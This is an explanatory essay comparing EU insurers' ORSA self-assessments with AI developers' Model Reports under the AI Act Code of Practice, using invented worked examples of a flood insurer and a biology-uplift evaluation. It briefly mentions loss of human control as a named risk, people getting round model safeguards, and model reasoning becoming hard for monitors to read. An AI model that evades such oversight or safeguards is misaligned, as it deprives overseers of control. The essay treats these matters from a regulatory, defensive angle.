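# Insurers' ORSA reports compared with frontier AI safety and security model reports

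## Insurers' and AI developers' risk reports: the two regimes

Insurers in the European Union must regularly assess their own risks, work out how much capital those risks call for, and report the results to the authority that supervises them. This exercise, called the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), is part of Solvency II, the EU's 2009 law for supervising insurers, which has applied since 2016. Developers of the most capable AI models have had a similar task since 2025. The EU's AI Act obliges them to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models. Many have also signed a Code of Practice, under which they write a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

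### Why insurers hold capital and also assess themselves

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, perhaps forty years later for a life annuity. Its customers cannot easily judge whether the money will be there, so the law gives that job to a supervisor, whose main purpose is to protect policyholders. Solvency II protects them mostly through capital requirements. An insurer must set aside enough to meet the claims it expects on the policies it has sold (its technical provisions). It must also have own funds, which are capital that can absorb unexpected losses. Own funds must at least equal the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which the directive sets at a loss that an insurer should exceed in only one year out of 200. An insurer with own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million has a solvency ratio of 150%.

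Most insurers calculate their SCR with a standard formula, and the rest use an internal model that their supervisor has approved. The same formula has to suit a motor insurer in Portugal and a life insurer in Sweden, so it makes assumptions about a typical business, some of which are lenient. For example, it requires no capital for the risk that a bond issued by an EU government in its own currency loses value because investors doubt that government's credit. An insurer that holds mostly bonds from a single indebted state may therefore report a comfortable solvency ratio even though it is fragile.

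The self-assessment is meant to catch such cases. Article 45 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the founding text of Solvency II, requires every insurer to assess how significantly its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind its SCR. This includes insurers with an internal model, whose assumptions can also become outdated. The insurer must also estimate its overall solvency needs based on its own strategy and risk tolerance, and check that it continuously meets the legal requirements.

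Article 45 expressly prevents the ORSA's result from becoming a new capital requirement. The SCR changes only under separate provisions, such as the one that lets a supervisor impose a capital add-on. An insurer can therefore report that it needs more capital than the formula yields without the report itself raising its legal minimum. This removes one reason to produce a flattering report, but others remain because the supervisor will read it and may act on it.

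A revised Solvency II applies from 30 January 2027 and still pairs a capital requirement with a self-assessment. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the national supervisors, published the last of its guidelines and draft technical standards for the revision in July 2026 (EIOPA, 2026).

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act covers, among other things, general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind well-known chatbots. It places extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public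 health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

In practice, the first test is whether the computation used to train a model reaches 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025) wrote that the category already included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4, among others, by this measure. Developers have released much stronger models since.

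Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may stem from them, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. CSET pointed out that a duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves a provider unsure what would count as fulfilling it.

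Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill that gap, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. It calls for a Model Report, and "the Code" here refers to this chapter.

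Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Under *Article 55*, however, following the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. That presumption belongs to European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that are eventually to replace the Code in this role. CSET described the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", but the Code's drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could, in principle, find that a company had followed the Code and still broken the Act.

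The benefits of being a Signatory are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they follow the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. A Signatory may withdraw at any time.

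The directive itself requires insurers to carry out an ORSA, and they cannot propose another document in its place. AI developers must comply with Article 55, but they can do so without a Model Report if they satisfy the Commission in another way.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must now address. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

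### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's public list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI was listed separately because it had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. The list does not show which chapters the other 21 signed, but they presumably accepted the whole Code, since the Commission identified only xAI as a partial signatory. Many of them are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA, that probably have no model with systemic risk, so likely far fewer than the 22 signatories owe the AI Office a Model Report.

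Meta is the most prominent developer not to have signed the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe, as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still had not signed by October 2026, when it launched a new flagship model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) closed. Three days later it released the weights of a less capable model, Muse Spark Open. The Next Web's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) noted that the Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, which must meet every obligation whatever their licence. Meta therefore has the same duties for any such model as a signatory would, but because it has not signed, it has to do more to explain how it meets them.

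The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list. Their absence is weaker evidence of not signing than Meta's open refusal, because the European Commission publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees.

### The documents

The main document on the insurance side is the ORSA supervisory report, in which an insurer gives its supervisor the results of its own risk and solvency assessment. Insurers do not normally publish this report.

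A Signatory of the Code writes two documents, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework applies across the company's models and describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and which risks it will accept. The company defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, and states the safeguards it would need at each one. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of its confirmation (Samwald and colleagues). The Model Report applies the Framework to one model and justifies the company's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. The company must submit this report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

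Several developers had written safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company chose the contents and can revise them. All three frameworks take much the same approach, in which the developer names levels of dangerous capability in advance and commits to stronger safeguards as its models approach or reach them. The Code's risk tiers work in the same way, so a Signatory that already had a framework could build on it. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports under its own policy, which are separate from any Model Report it submits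 under the Code.

These voluntary documents matter to a comparison because outsiders can read them. The Code calls for public summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports only if, and to the extent that, they are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and CSET criticised it for limiting outside scrutiny. Public evidence about the official reports of both insurers and developers consists largely of the rules for writing them and what supervisors later disclose. Evidence of how a developer reasons about a particular model comes mainly from what it has chosen to publish.

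### The case for comparing them, and the main difficulty

In both regimes, the supervised firm writes the first account of its own risk. This makes sense because the insurer knows its contracts and plans, and the developer knows how it trained a model and what the model did in testing. A supervisor would spend years collecting this information from scratch. The obvious weakness is that the firm has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion.

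Insurers have been producing ORSAs for roughly a decade, while the Code is little more than a year old, so for now AI developers have more to learn from insurers than the reverse. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company answers for systemic risk, also relates those rules to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

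An insurer chooses its own risk tolerance, but it must always meet the SCR, a minimum set by law. An AI developer also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and nothing comparable to the SCR limits its choice. It does have to set its criteria in advance, which, as CSET observed, keeps it from loosening them just before a release. The AI regime therefore has to rely mostly on self-assessment, which in insurance supplements a legal standard.

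The larger difficulty is that different people suffer if the reports are wrong. An ORSA is about losses that the insurer bears, while the harm in a Model Report falls mostly on other people. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Code requires every Signatory to consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, offensive cyber operations, and harmful manipulation.

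An insurer's failure can also hurt other people, because policyholders may go unpaid. But that harm reaches them through the insurer's balance sheet, where shareholders' capital absorbs losses first, so adding capital makes the harm less likely. A developer's capital does not protect people in this way. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, the victims might never have dealt with the developer, and a larger reserve would not have prevented the attack. Safeguards such as training the model to refuse, restricting who can use it, protecting it from theft, or not releasing it might have prevented it.

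Insurers' risks are also easier to measure than AI developers'. Insurers work in euros and often have long records of past claims, although they struggle to estimate rare catastrophes. Developers have no comparable record for the worst outcomes they consider, and the Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A supervisor can compare an insurer's estimate of its needs with the SCR and ask about the gap, but has to assess a Model Report by judging its argument.

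Insurers and AI developers also have different incentives. An insurer's owners could lose their capital if they underestimate its risks, which gives them some reason to want an accurate ORSA. That reason weakens as the insurer nears insolvency, when further losses fall on policyholders. A developer risks fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but after a large accident these could amount to a small fraction of the total harm. A method that works for insurers partly because they bear their own losses may therefore work less well for AI developers, which makes external checks more important.

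## How an insurer carries out an ORSA and what it sends its supervisor

An insurer starts an ORSA with a written policy, makes three assessments, decides what to do about the results, and then reports to its supervisor. An invented company that sells home and motor insurance can illustrate these steps. The standard formula gives it an SCR of €300 million. Its own funds are €390 million, so its solvency ratio is 130%. It operates nationwide, but nearly all of its flood cover is in one river valley.

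The binding rules are short. Article 45 of the directive lists the assessments, and Article 306 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, the Commission's detailed rules under the directive, lists the contents of the supervisory report. Much of the practical detail comes from the 20 guidelines in EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, which have applied since 2016. EIOPA addressed them to national supervisors, which must make every effort to comply and give EIOPA their reasons if they don't. The guidelines focus on what an ORSA should achieve and mostly leave the method to the insurer.

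### The policy

Under Guideline 3, an insurer should have at least four documents: a policy for the ORSA, a record of each ORSA, an internal report on each ORSA and a supervisory report. The policy carries over from one ORSA to the next, but the insurer produces the other three each time.

Under Guideline 4, the policy must describe the procedures for the ORSA and explain how the insurer's risk profile, approved risk tolerance limits and overall solvency needs are related. It must also cover the methods, including data quality standards, how often the insurer repeats the assessment and why that is often enough, and which events would trigger an extra one. The insurer must also describe its stress tests, which estimate the damage from a given bad event, and any reverse stress tests, which start from the insurer's failure and work back to what could cause it.

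The board approves the policy. Suppose the flood insurer's board sets a tolerance limit in it that requires own funds always to be at least 110% of what the company itself thinks it needs. The board could later change that limit, for example to a lower one after seeing the year's figures, but it would have to do so openly.

### Overall solvency needs

In the first of the three assessments in Article 45(1) of the Solvency II Directive, the insurer estimates its overall solvency needs, taking into account its specific risk profile, tolerance limits and business strategy.

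An insurer starts its ORSA by listing its material risks. For the flood insurer, these include storms, motor claims, falling bond prices and, above all, flooding in the valley. It insures 10,000 buildings on the valley floor. Its engineers estimate that a flood of a size expected once in 200 years would damage 8,000 of them at an average cost of €25,000, or €200 million in total. The insurer estimates that a once-in-200-years loss from all its other risks combined would be €275 million.

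Simply adding the two would give €475 million, which is too much, because the worst flood and the worst year for everything else are unlikely to coincide. If flood losses are independent of the rest, a common method is to square the two amounts, add the squares and take the square root:

√(200² + 275²) ≈ 340

The insurer therefore puts its own need at €340 million. Its own funds are 115% of that, which is within the board's limit.

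An insurer could have used a very different method to reach its figure. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) accepts methods ranging from simple stress tests to sophisticated economic models, which don't have to meet the standards for an internal model that calculates the SCR. Some respondents worried that the ORSA could overburden small and medium-sized insurers, and wanted the guidelines to state that an ORSA need be no more detailed than the insurer's standard formula or internal model. EIOPA replied that it did not intend small insurers with simple risks to do anything more complex than the SCR calculation, but it refused to make this a general rule. Such a rule would have defeated much of the ORSA's purpose, because an insurer could then have ignored any risk the standard formula leaves out.

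The SCR counts only risks that an insurer can quantify. Guideline 7 requires the insurer to put a figure on its capital needs and to describe the other means it needs to deal with *all* its material risks, whether or not it can quantify them. Dealing with the risks it can't quantify is the part of an ORSA closest to an AI developer's task. For example, if the flood insurer took a year to settle 8,000 claims in the valley, it could lose customers across the country, and nobody can say with any confidence how many. Under EIOPA's explanation, the insurer may rely largely on judgement to assess such a risk, as long as it can show its reasoning. It could sign contracts now with outside loss adjusters, who would help it inspect the damage quickly after a flood, and describe those contracts in its ORSA. That would probably be more sensible than holding capital against the risk.

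Insurers may also account for actions they would take in a crisis, such as cancelling a dividend or raising premiums. EIOPA expects them to check whether those actions would still work under stress. For example, an insurer that plans to sell new shares after a major flood has to consider that other insurers may be trying to do the same.

### Continuous compliance

In the second assessment, the insurer checks whether it complies at all times with the capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions, the money set aside for expected claims. The capital requirements are the SCR and a lower floor called the Minimum Capital Requirement. For this assessment, the insurer must value its assets and liabilities on the Solvency II basis, whereas in the first, which covers its overall solvency needs, it may use another basis if it explains why and estimates the effect.

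Under Guideline 10, insurers should look at possible changes in their risk profile, and at the amount and quality of their own funds over the whole business planning period. Quality matters because some own funds have an end date. Suppose €60 million of the flood insurer's own funds is a subordinated loan that falls due in two years. The lender of such a loan is repaid only after policyholders have been paid. If nothing else changes, own funds will drop to €330 million when the loan falls due. That is still 110% of the SCR, so the company would comply with the law. But it is only 97% of the €340 million the company believes it needs, well below the board's limit.

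The insurer's actuaries contribute the part on technical provisions, the money set aside for ordinary claims. Under Guideline 11, they advise on whether the insurer would continuously meet the rules for calculating these provisions, and identify the risks that arise from uncertainty in the calculation. If the provisions are too low, the insurer's own funds look larger than they are, and every ratio in the ORSA is too favourable.

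### How far the insurer departs from the formula

In the third assessment, the insurer compares its risk profile with the assumptions behind its SCR. EIOPA has published the standard formula's assumptions to make this comparison possible. Under Guideline 12, the insurer can start with a qualitative analysis and stop there if it finds no significant deviation. Otherwise it has to quantify the deviation.

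The flood insurer can't stop there. The standard formula calculates flood losses from the sums insured in broad geographical zones, with factors that suit a typical mix of buildings in each zone. Some of those buildings would normally stand on hills. Nearly all of this company's are on the valley floor, where one flood can reach most of them. Suppose the formula puts its 1-in-200-year flood loss at €120 million, against its own estimate of €200 million, and that the company agrees with the formula about everything else. The same calculation as before then gives the SCR:

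√(120² + 275²) ≈ 300

(The real formula has many more components and assumes some correlation between them, but it combines them in a similar way.) Because of diversification, the extra €80 million of flood risk adds only €40 million to the total, which is the whole difference between the SCR and the company's own need.

The gap between the two totals would prove little without the breakdown. EIOPA warned that overall solvency needs and the SCR are not readily comparable, since insurers may calculate them on different bases. A second insurer might have the same SCR of €300 million and own need of €340 million, even though its risks match the formula perfectly. It holds more because it wants a high credit rating, which requires it to survive rarer losses than the SCR covers. Its extra €40 million comes from that commercial choice rather than from an error in the formula. A longer time horizon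 or planned management actions could also produce a gap. The flood insurer avoids this problem by using the same confidence level and one-year horizon as the SCR.

If the formula overstated the flood insurer's motor risk by about as much as it understated its flood risk, the two totals would agree and could hide both errors. EIOPA therefore expects insurers to examine the separate modules of the calculation and the correlations between them, as well as any risks the formula leaves out.

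Insurers with an internal model carry out this assessment too. Their model must play an important role in the ORSA, but running it may not be enough, because they also have to consider risks the model leaves out and how these interact with the ones it covers.

### Capital or other means

EIOPA expects an insurer that finds a significant deviation to consider how to respond. The insurer could change its business so that the formula fits it better, or reduce its risk in some other way. It could also ask its supervisor to approve an internal model for all or some of its risks, or apply to replace some of the formula's parameters with its own where the law allows this, which it doesn't for the flood factors. If the insurer leaves a significant deviation in place, its supervisor may consider a capital add-on.

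The flood insurer could hold more capital. To stay within the board's limit, it needs own funds of €374 million (110% of €340 million), so it would have to replace €44 million of the loan when the loan falls due. This would cost about €3.5 million a year if investors want 8% a year more than the money earns in safe bonds.

It could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer could agree to pay the part of any flood loss between €120 million and €200 million. The company's own loss in the 1-in-200-year flood would then be €120 million, and its need would fall back to about €300 million.

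| € million | Standard formula | Own view | Own view with reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood loss, 1 year in 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| All other risks | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Total after diversification | 300 | 340 | 300 |
| Own funds today, as a share of the total | 130% | 115% | 130% |
| Own funds after the loan falls due, as a share of the total | 110% | 97% | 110% |

If the reinsurer charges €2.5 million a year, reinsurance is cheaper than new capital. However, the SCR would hardly change, because the formula assumes a flood loss of €120 million and the contract covers only losses above that amount. A company that looked only at its SCR would therefore see no benefit from the reinsurance, which is worth buying only on the company's own assessment of flood risk in the valley.

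The table slightly overstates the benefit of reinsurance, since it assumes that the reinsurer always pays. The insurer has to assess how effective the contract is, because the reinsurer might be in financial trouble after a great flood, or the contract might cover only one flood a year. EIOPA explains that where a contract doesn't effectively transfer the risk, the insurer must take this into account in its overall solvency needs.

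The company could also reduce the risk at its source by taking no new customers on the valley floor, raising the share of each claim that customers pay themselves, or offering a discount for flood barriers. These measures work more slowly than reinsurance, and some make the insurance less useful to the people who live there.

### The record and the two reports

The insurer keeps the full working in the record. According to EIOPA, it should be detailed enough for a qualified third party to evaluate the assessments. EIOPA expects it to contain, among other things:

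- an analysis of each risk, and an explanation of how the insurer manages risks that it doesn't cover with own funds
- the assumptions and the reasons for them, the stress tests, and how the insurer assessed uncertainty in its data
- an amount or a range for the overall solvency needs, over one year and over a longer period
- the deviations from the SCR's assumptions, and how the insurer has reacted or will react
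- action plans, with reasons and timing
- how the board challenged the work.

The flood insurer's record would have to state that the €25,000 average claim comes from only a handful of past floods. If the true average were €20,000, the company's overall need would be about €318 million, and at €30,000 it would be about €365 million. Reporting this range would be more honest than reporting €340 million alone. It would also help the board challenge the estimate, for instance by asking why the engineers chose the middle of the range when building costs are rising.

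The internal report is for the insurer's own staff. Guideline 6 requires the insurer to communicate at least the results and conclusions to all relevant staff once the board has approved them. At the flood insurer, this would include the underwriters who accept new customers in the valley and the team that buys reinsurance, both of whom need enough detail to act on.

The supervisory report goes to the national supervisor. As the Commission adopted it, Article 306 requires four things in it:

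1. the qualitative and quantitative results of the ORSA, and the conclusions that the insurer draws from them
2. the methods and main assumptions
3. the overall solvency needs, and a comparison of them with the regulatory capital requirements and the insurer's own funds
4. qualitative information on how far the SCR fails to reflect the insurer's quantifiable risks, with figures where the deviations are significant.

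For the third item, the flood insurer would set €340 million beside its SCR of €300 million and its own funds of €390 million, and add that own funds will fall to €330 million in two years. For the fourth, it might write:

> The standard formula puts the company's 1-in-200-year flood loss at €120 million. The company's own estimate is €200 million, because 10,000 of the buildings it insures are on one valley floor and a single flood could damage most of them. This raises its overall solvency needs to €340 million, €40 million above the SCR. Both figures use a one-year horizon and the same confidence level, and the company has found no other significant deviation. Before the subordinated loan falls due, it will buy reinsurance for flood losses between €120 million and €200 million.

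A supervisor can follow up on a paragraph like this by asking for the engineers' study, comparing the average claim with those of other insurers in the valley, and checking a year later whether the company bought the reinsurance.

If the internal report is detailed enough for the supervisor, the insurer may submit the same document, and any of the four documents may refer to existing papers. This reduces duplicate work. Using the same report for both audiences may also make it more trustworthy, since the company has less room to tell its supervisor one thing and its managers another.

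### Using the results

Article 45 makes the ORSA an integral part of the insurer's business strategy and requires the insurer to take it into account in its strategic decisions. EIOPA's explanation states that an insurer does not comply with the ORSA requirement merely by producing a report or filling in templates. Under Guideline 13, the insurer must take the results into account in at least capital management, business planning, and product development and design.

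The choice between new capital and reinsurance was a capital management decision, and raising deductibles for valley customers would be a product design decision. The ORSA can also inform business planning by showing that two equally large opportunities carry very different risks. Suppose the flood insurer wants to add 3,000 homes and can find them either further down the same valley or beside a river on the other side of the country. Either group would produce €60 million of claims in a 1-in-200-year flood. In the same valley, one flood would hit both the new and the existing homes, so the flood loss would rise to €260 million and the company's overall need, before reinsurance, would rise from €340 million to about €378 million. Beside the other river, where floods happen independently, the need would rise only to about €345 million.

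Before an insurer takes a major decision that may materially affect its risks or own funds, EIOPA expects it to consider the decision through the ORSA. The insurer doesn't need to carry out a complete new ORSA, and can instead work out how the decision would change the results of the last one.

These requirements are harder to check than the contents of a report. A supervisor can see whether a report contains the four items listed in Article 306. To find out whether the ORSA changed a decision, it has to look at board minutes, prices and reinsurance contracts. Even those records may not be enough, because the company may have made the decision first and added the reasoning later.

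### The shortening of the guidelines in 2026

When EIOPA consulted on the ORSA guidelines in 2014, respondents complained that the guidelines were too detailed and included some documentation and stress testing that the law did not prescribe. EIOPA replied that appropriate documentation was a central part of the general rules on governance, and that insurers could not plan for future developments without analysing scenarios.

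Twelve years later, EIOPA itself proposed cuts. On 15 April 2026, it opened a consultation on shortening 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including the ORSA set, as part of an effort to simplify EU regulation (EIOPA, 2026). The 13 sets contain 294 guidelines, and EIOPA generally aimed to shorten its guidelines by at least 25% where possible. Hadjistyllis (2026) writes in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* that the plan would delete about 83 guidelines, or 28%, some of them from the ORSA set. EIOPA proposed deleting guidelines because the revised Solvency II framework already covers the point or because the practice is so well established that the guideline is no longer needed. Its announcement names the ORSA and the system of governance but doesn't list individual deletions, which are in the consultation paper.

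Insurers' reply to this was lukewarm. Insurance Europe, in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), supported simplification and accepted the removal of duplicates, but pointed out that deleting a guideline does not reduce an insurer's work if the underlying law stays in force and supervisors expect the same evidence. The federation was more worried about losing guidelines that EIOPA considered "well-known", because small insurers and new entrants may still rely on them. Its only comment on the ORSA was a short request that EIOPA keep it clear how the assessment feeds into strategic decisions and risk management.

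The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), in a response with the same title, objected to the second reason more directly. It argued that a practice may be well established because a guideline requires it, and may fade as supervisors' staff who remember the old text leave. The association made this point about the guidelines in general and did not comment specifically on the ORSA set. Its argument is plausible, but it would also justify keeping almost any guideline forever.

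The effect on the ORSA depends on which provisions of the guidelines EIOPA deletes. It cannot remove the requirements for the three assessments or the supervisory report, because they are set out in the directive and the delegated regulation. The internal report to staff, the detailed contents of the policy and the explicit mention of product design depend much more on the guidelines, so deleting those provisions could matter more in practice.

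By late September 2026 EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third, according to Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, a Spanish trade news report. Inese did not break down the 25 sets, but they probably include the ORSA guidelines, since EIOPA had streamlined only nine other sets before the April consultation. The revised guidelines take effect with the rest of the Solvency II revision in January 2027.

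## What a Model Report contains and how it maps onto the ORSA documents

When a Signatory of the Code releases a model with systemic risk, it must tell the AI Office what the model can do, what could go wrong, which safeguards it has put in place and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, describe the contents of this Model Report in far more detail than Article 306 does for an insurer's supervisory report.

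An invented developer can illustrate them, as the flood insurer did for the ORSA. The company has trained a new model and worries most that the model could help someone with basic training in biology make a weapon.

### The contents of the report

Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the model's architecture, its training method and data, what it can do and tends to do, and how it differs from the company's other models on the market. The developer also describes how it expects people to use the model, including its own staff, who may use it to build or test other models. Finally, it specifies the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything).

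Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for going ahead, which depend on the evidence that Measure 7.3 requires. The developer first explains how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and the steps by which the model could contribute to harm. It then gives all evaluation results that help explain those risks. It describes how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and, where possible, how the scores compare with human scores.

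Suppose the invented developer uses a harmless laboratory task that needs much the same skills as the dangerous one. It recruits 150 volunteers with basic training in biology and divides them at random into three groups of 50. In the first group, which has only the internet, 10 people (20%) finish the task. In the second, which also has a version of the model without safeguards, 18 people (36%) finish. In the third, which has the version the developer wants to sell, 11 people (22%) finish. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to give the AI Office a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, and the results from the second and third groups provide it.

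The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the task was badly worded or that the test software kept crashing. A few transcripts can reveal faults that a table of scores doesn't show, and random selection prevents the developer from choosing only flattering ones. But if a fault affects one run in ten, five random samples will miss it nearly 60% of the time, so the AI Office may ask for more. The developer must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Article 306 requires nothing like this from insurers. A similar rule would have the flood insurer attach five random claims files from the valley to its report.

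Measure 7.3 also covers safeguards and their limitations. One limitation the Code gives as an example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to spot. For security, the developer names the attackers it aims to keep out. These must include groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

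Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes any available reports from independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, but does not have to endorse them. If no independent external evaluator took part in testing, the developer must justify not having one.

Measure 7.5 is unusual because it covers more than the model itself. The developer reports anything about the model that materially changes the risks the AI Office has to deal with, such as a new way to improve capabilities, a much more efficient architecture, or reasoning that is harder for humans to read. The AI Office could use this information when it supervises other companies. For example, if one developer reports that its model's written reasoning has become hard to follow, the AI Office could ask the others whether their monitoring relies on reading such reasoning.

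Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. If the AI Office considers a Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send, without delay, an interim version containing the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape.

### Estimating the risk

Measure 3.4 requires a Signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The Signatory may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", as a pair of judgements such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. The last format is much like an insurer's estimate, but the Code doesn't rank the three formats.

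The invented developer would struggle to produce a figure in euros. Its test shows that the unprotected model raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 36%. To estimate the probability of an attack from that result, the company would have to know how many people want to make such a weapon, how many would use its model, and how often they would fail at the steps the test left out. If each person who tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of an attack in a given year is about 1 in 1,000 if 10 people try and about 1 in 10 if 1,000 people try. The company can't determine from the laboratory test which of these is closer to the truth.

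The flood insurer also had to guess its average claim, but varying that guess across its plausible range changed the insurer's overall need by less than 10% in either direction.

Describing a risk's likelihood in words avoids false precision, but one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. For a risk of mass casualties, that difference could decide whether the model should be on sale. A developer that prefers words could reduce this problem by stating the range of probabilities each word covers.

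### Accepting the risk

Under Measure 4.1, the Signatory decides whether an estimated risk is acceptable using criteria that it sets and justifies in its Framework. For each of the four risks that the Code names (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), the criteria must include systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, the Signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

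The invented developer's second tier for biology begins where people with the unprotected model finish the task twice as often as people with only the internet, which here means 40%. The measured rate was 36%, but with only 50 people in the group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin to account for such errors in testing, later improvements to the model, and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. The company's Framework therefore treats the tier as reached from 30%, so the model needs the second tier's safeguards.

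Reaching a tier doesn't in itself forbid a release. It changes what the developer has to show. The reasons for proceeding under Measure 7.2 might read:

> Without safeguards, 36% of volunteers using the model finished the test task, compared with 20% using only the internet. This is within our safety margin for tier 2, so we have applied that tier's safeguards. With them, 22% finished the task, and specialist testers found no reliable way round them in three weeks. We therefore consider the risk acceptable. That judgement would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way round the safeguards, or if we connected the model to laboratory equipment.

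The last sentence is there because Measure 7.2 requires the developer to name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. The developer must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

If the developer can't justify the risk, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding. The developer has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

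### The two sets of documents

An insurer has an ORSA policy, a record of each ORSA, an internal report and a supervisory report. Three of these have a counterpart under the Code.

| Insurer | AI developer | What matches | Only the insurer has | Only the developer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA policy | Framework | Methods, limits set in advance, triggers for a new assessment | A link between risk limits and capital needs | Conditions under which it may not release a model |
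| ORSA record | Documentation under Measure 10.1 | The detail behind the conclusions | A record that a qualified outsider could use to evaluate the whole assessment | A technical description of the product |
| ORSA internal report | No required document | | Results for all relevant staff | |
| ORSA supervisory report | Model Report | Results, methods, main assumptions | A comparison with own funds and the SCR | Random test samples, outsiders' reports, conditions that would undo the conclusion |

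The ORSA policy and the Framework both stay in place from one assessment to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as a template to fit the Code. It has sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks, safeguards, testing standards, Model Reports, and who is responsible for what. An insurer's risk manager would recognise most of these subjects, apart from the technical ones.

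An ORSA policy sets out how the insurer assesses its needs and which limits it has chosen. If the flood insurer's own funds fall below 110% of its need, its board must act, but the ORSA rules don't stop the company from selling more policies. A Framework constrains the business more directly because it contains the criteria for deciding whether a developer may release a model. But the developer writes those criteria itself, and lenient ones will rarely stop a release. The AI Office can therefore learn as much from how the developer justifies its tiers as from any single Model Report.

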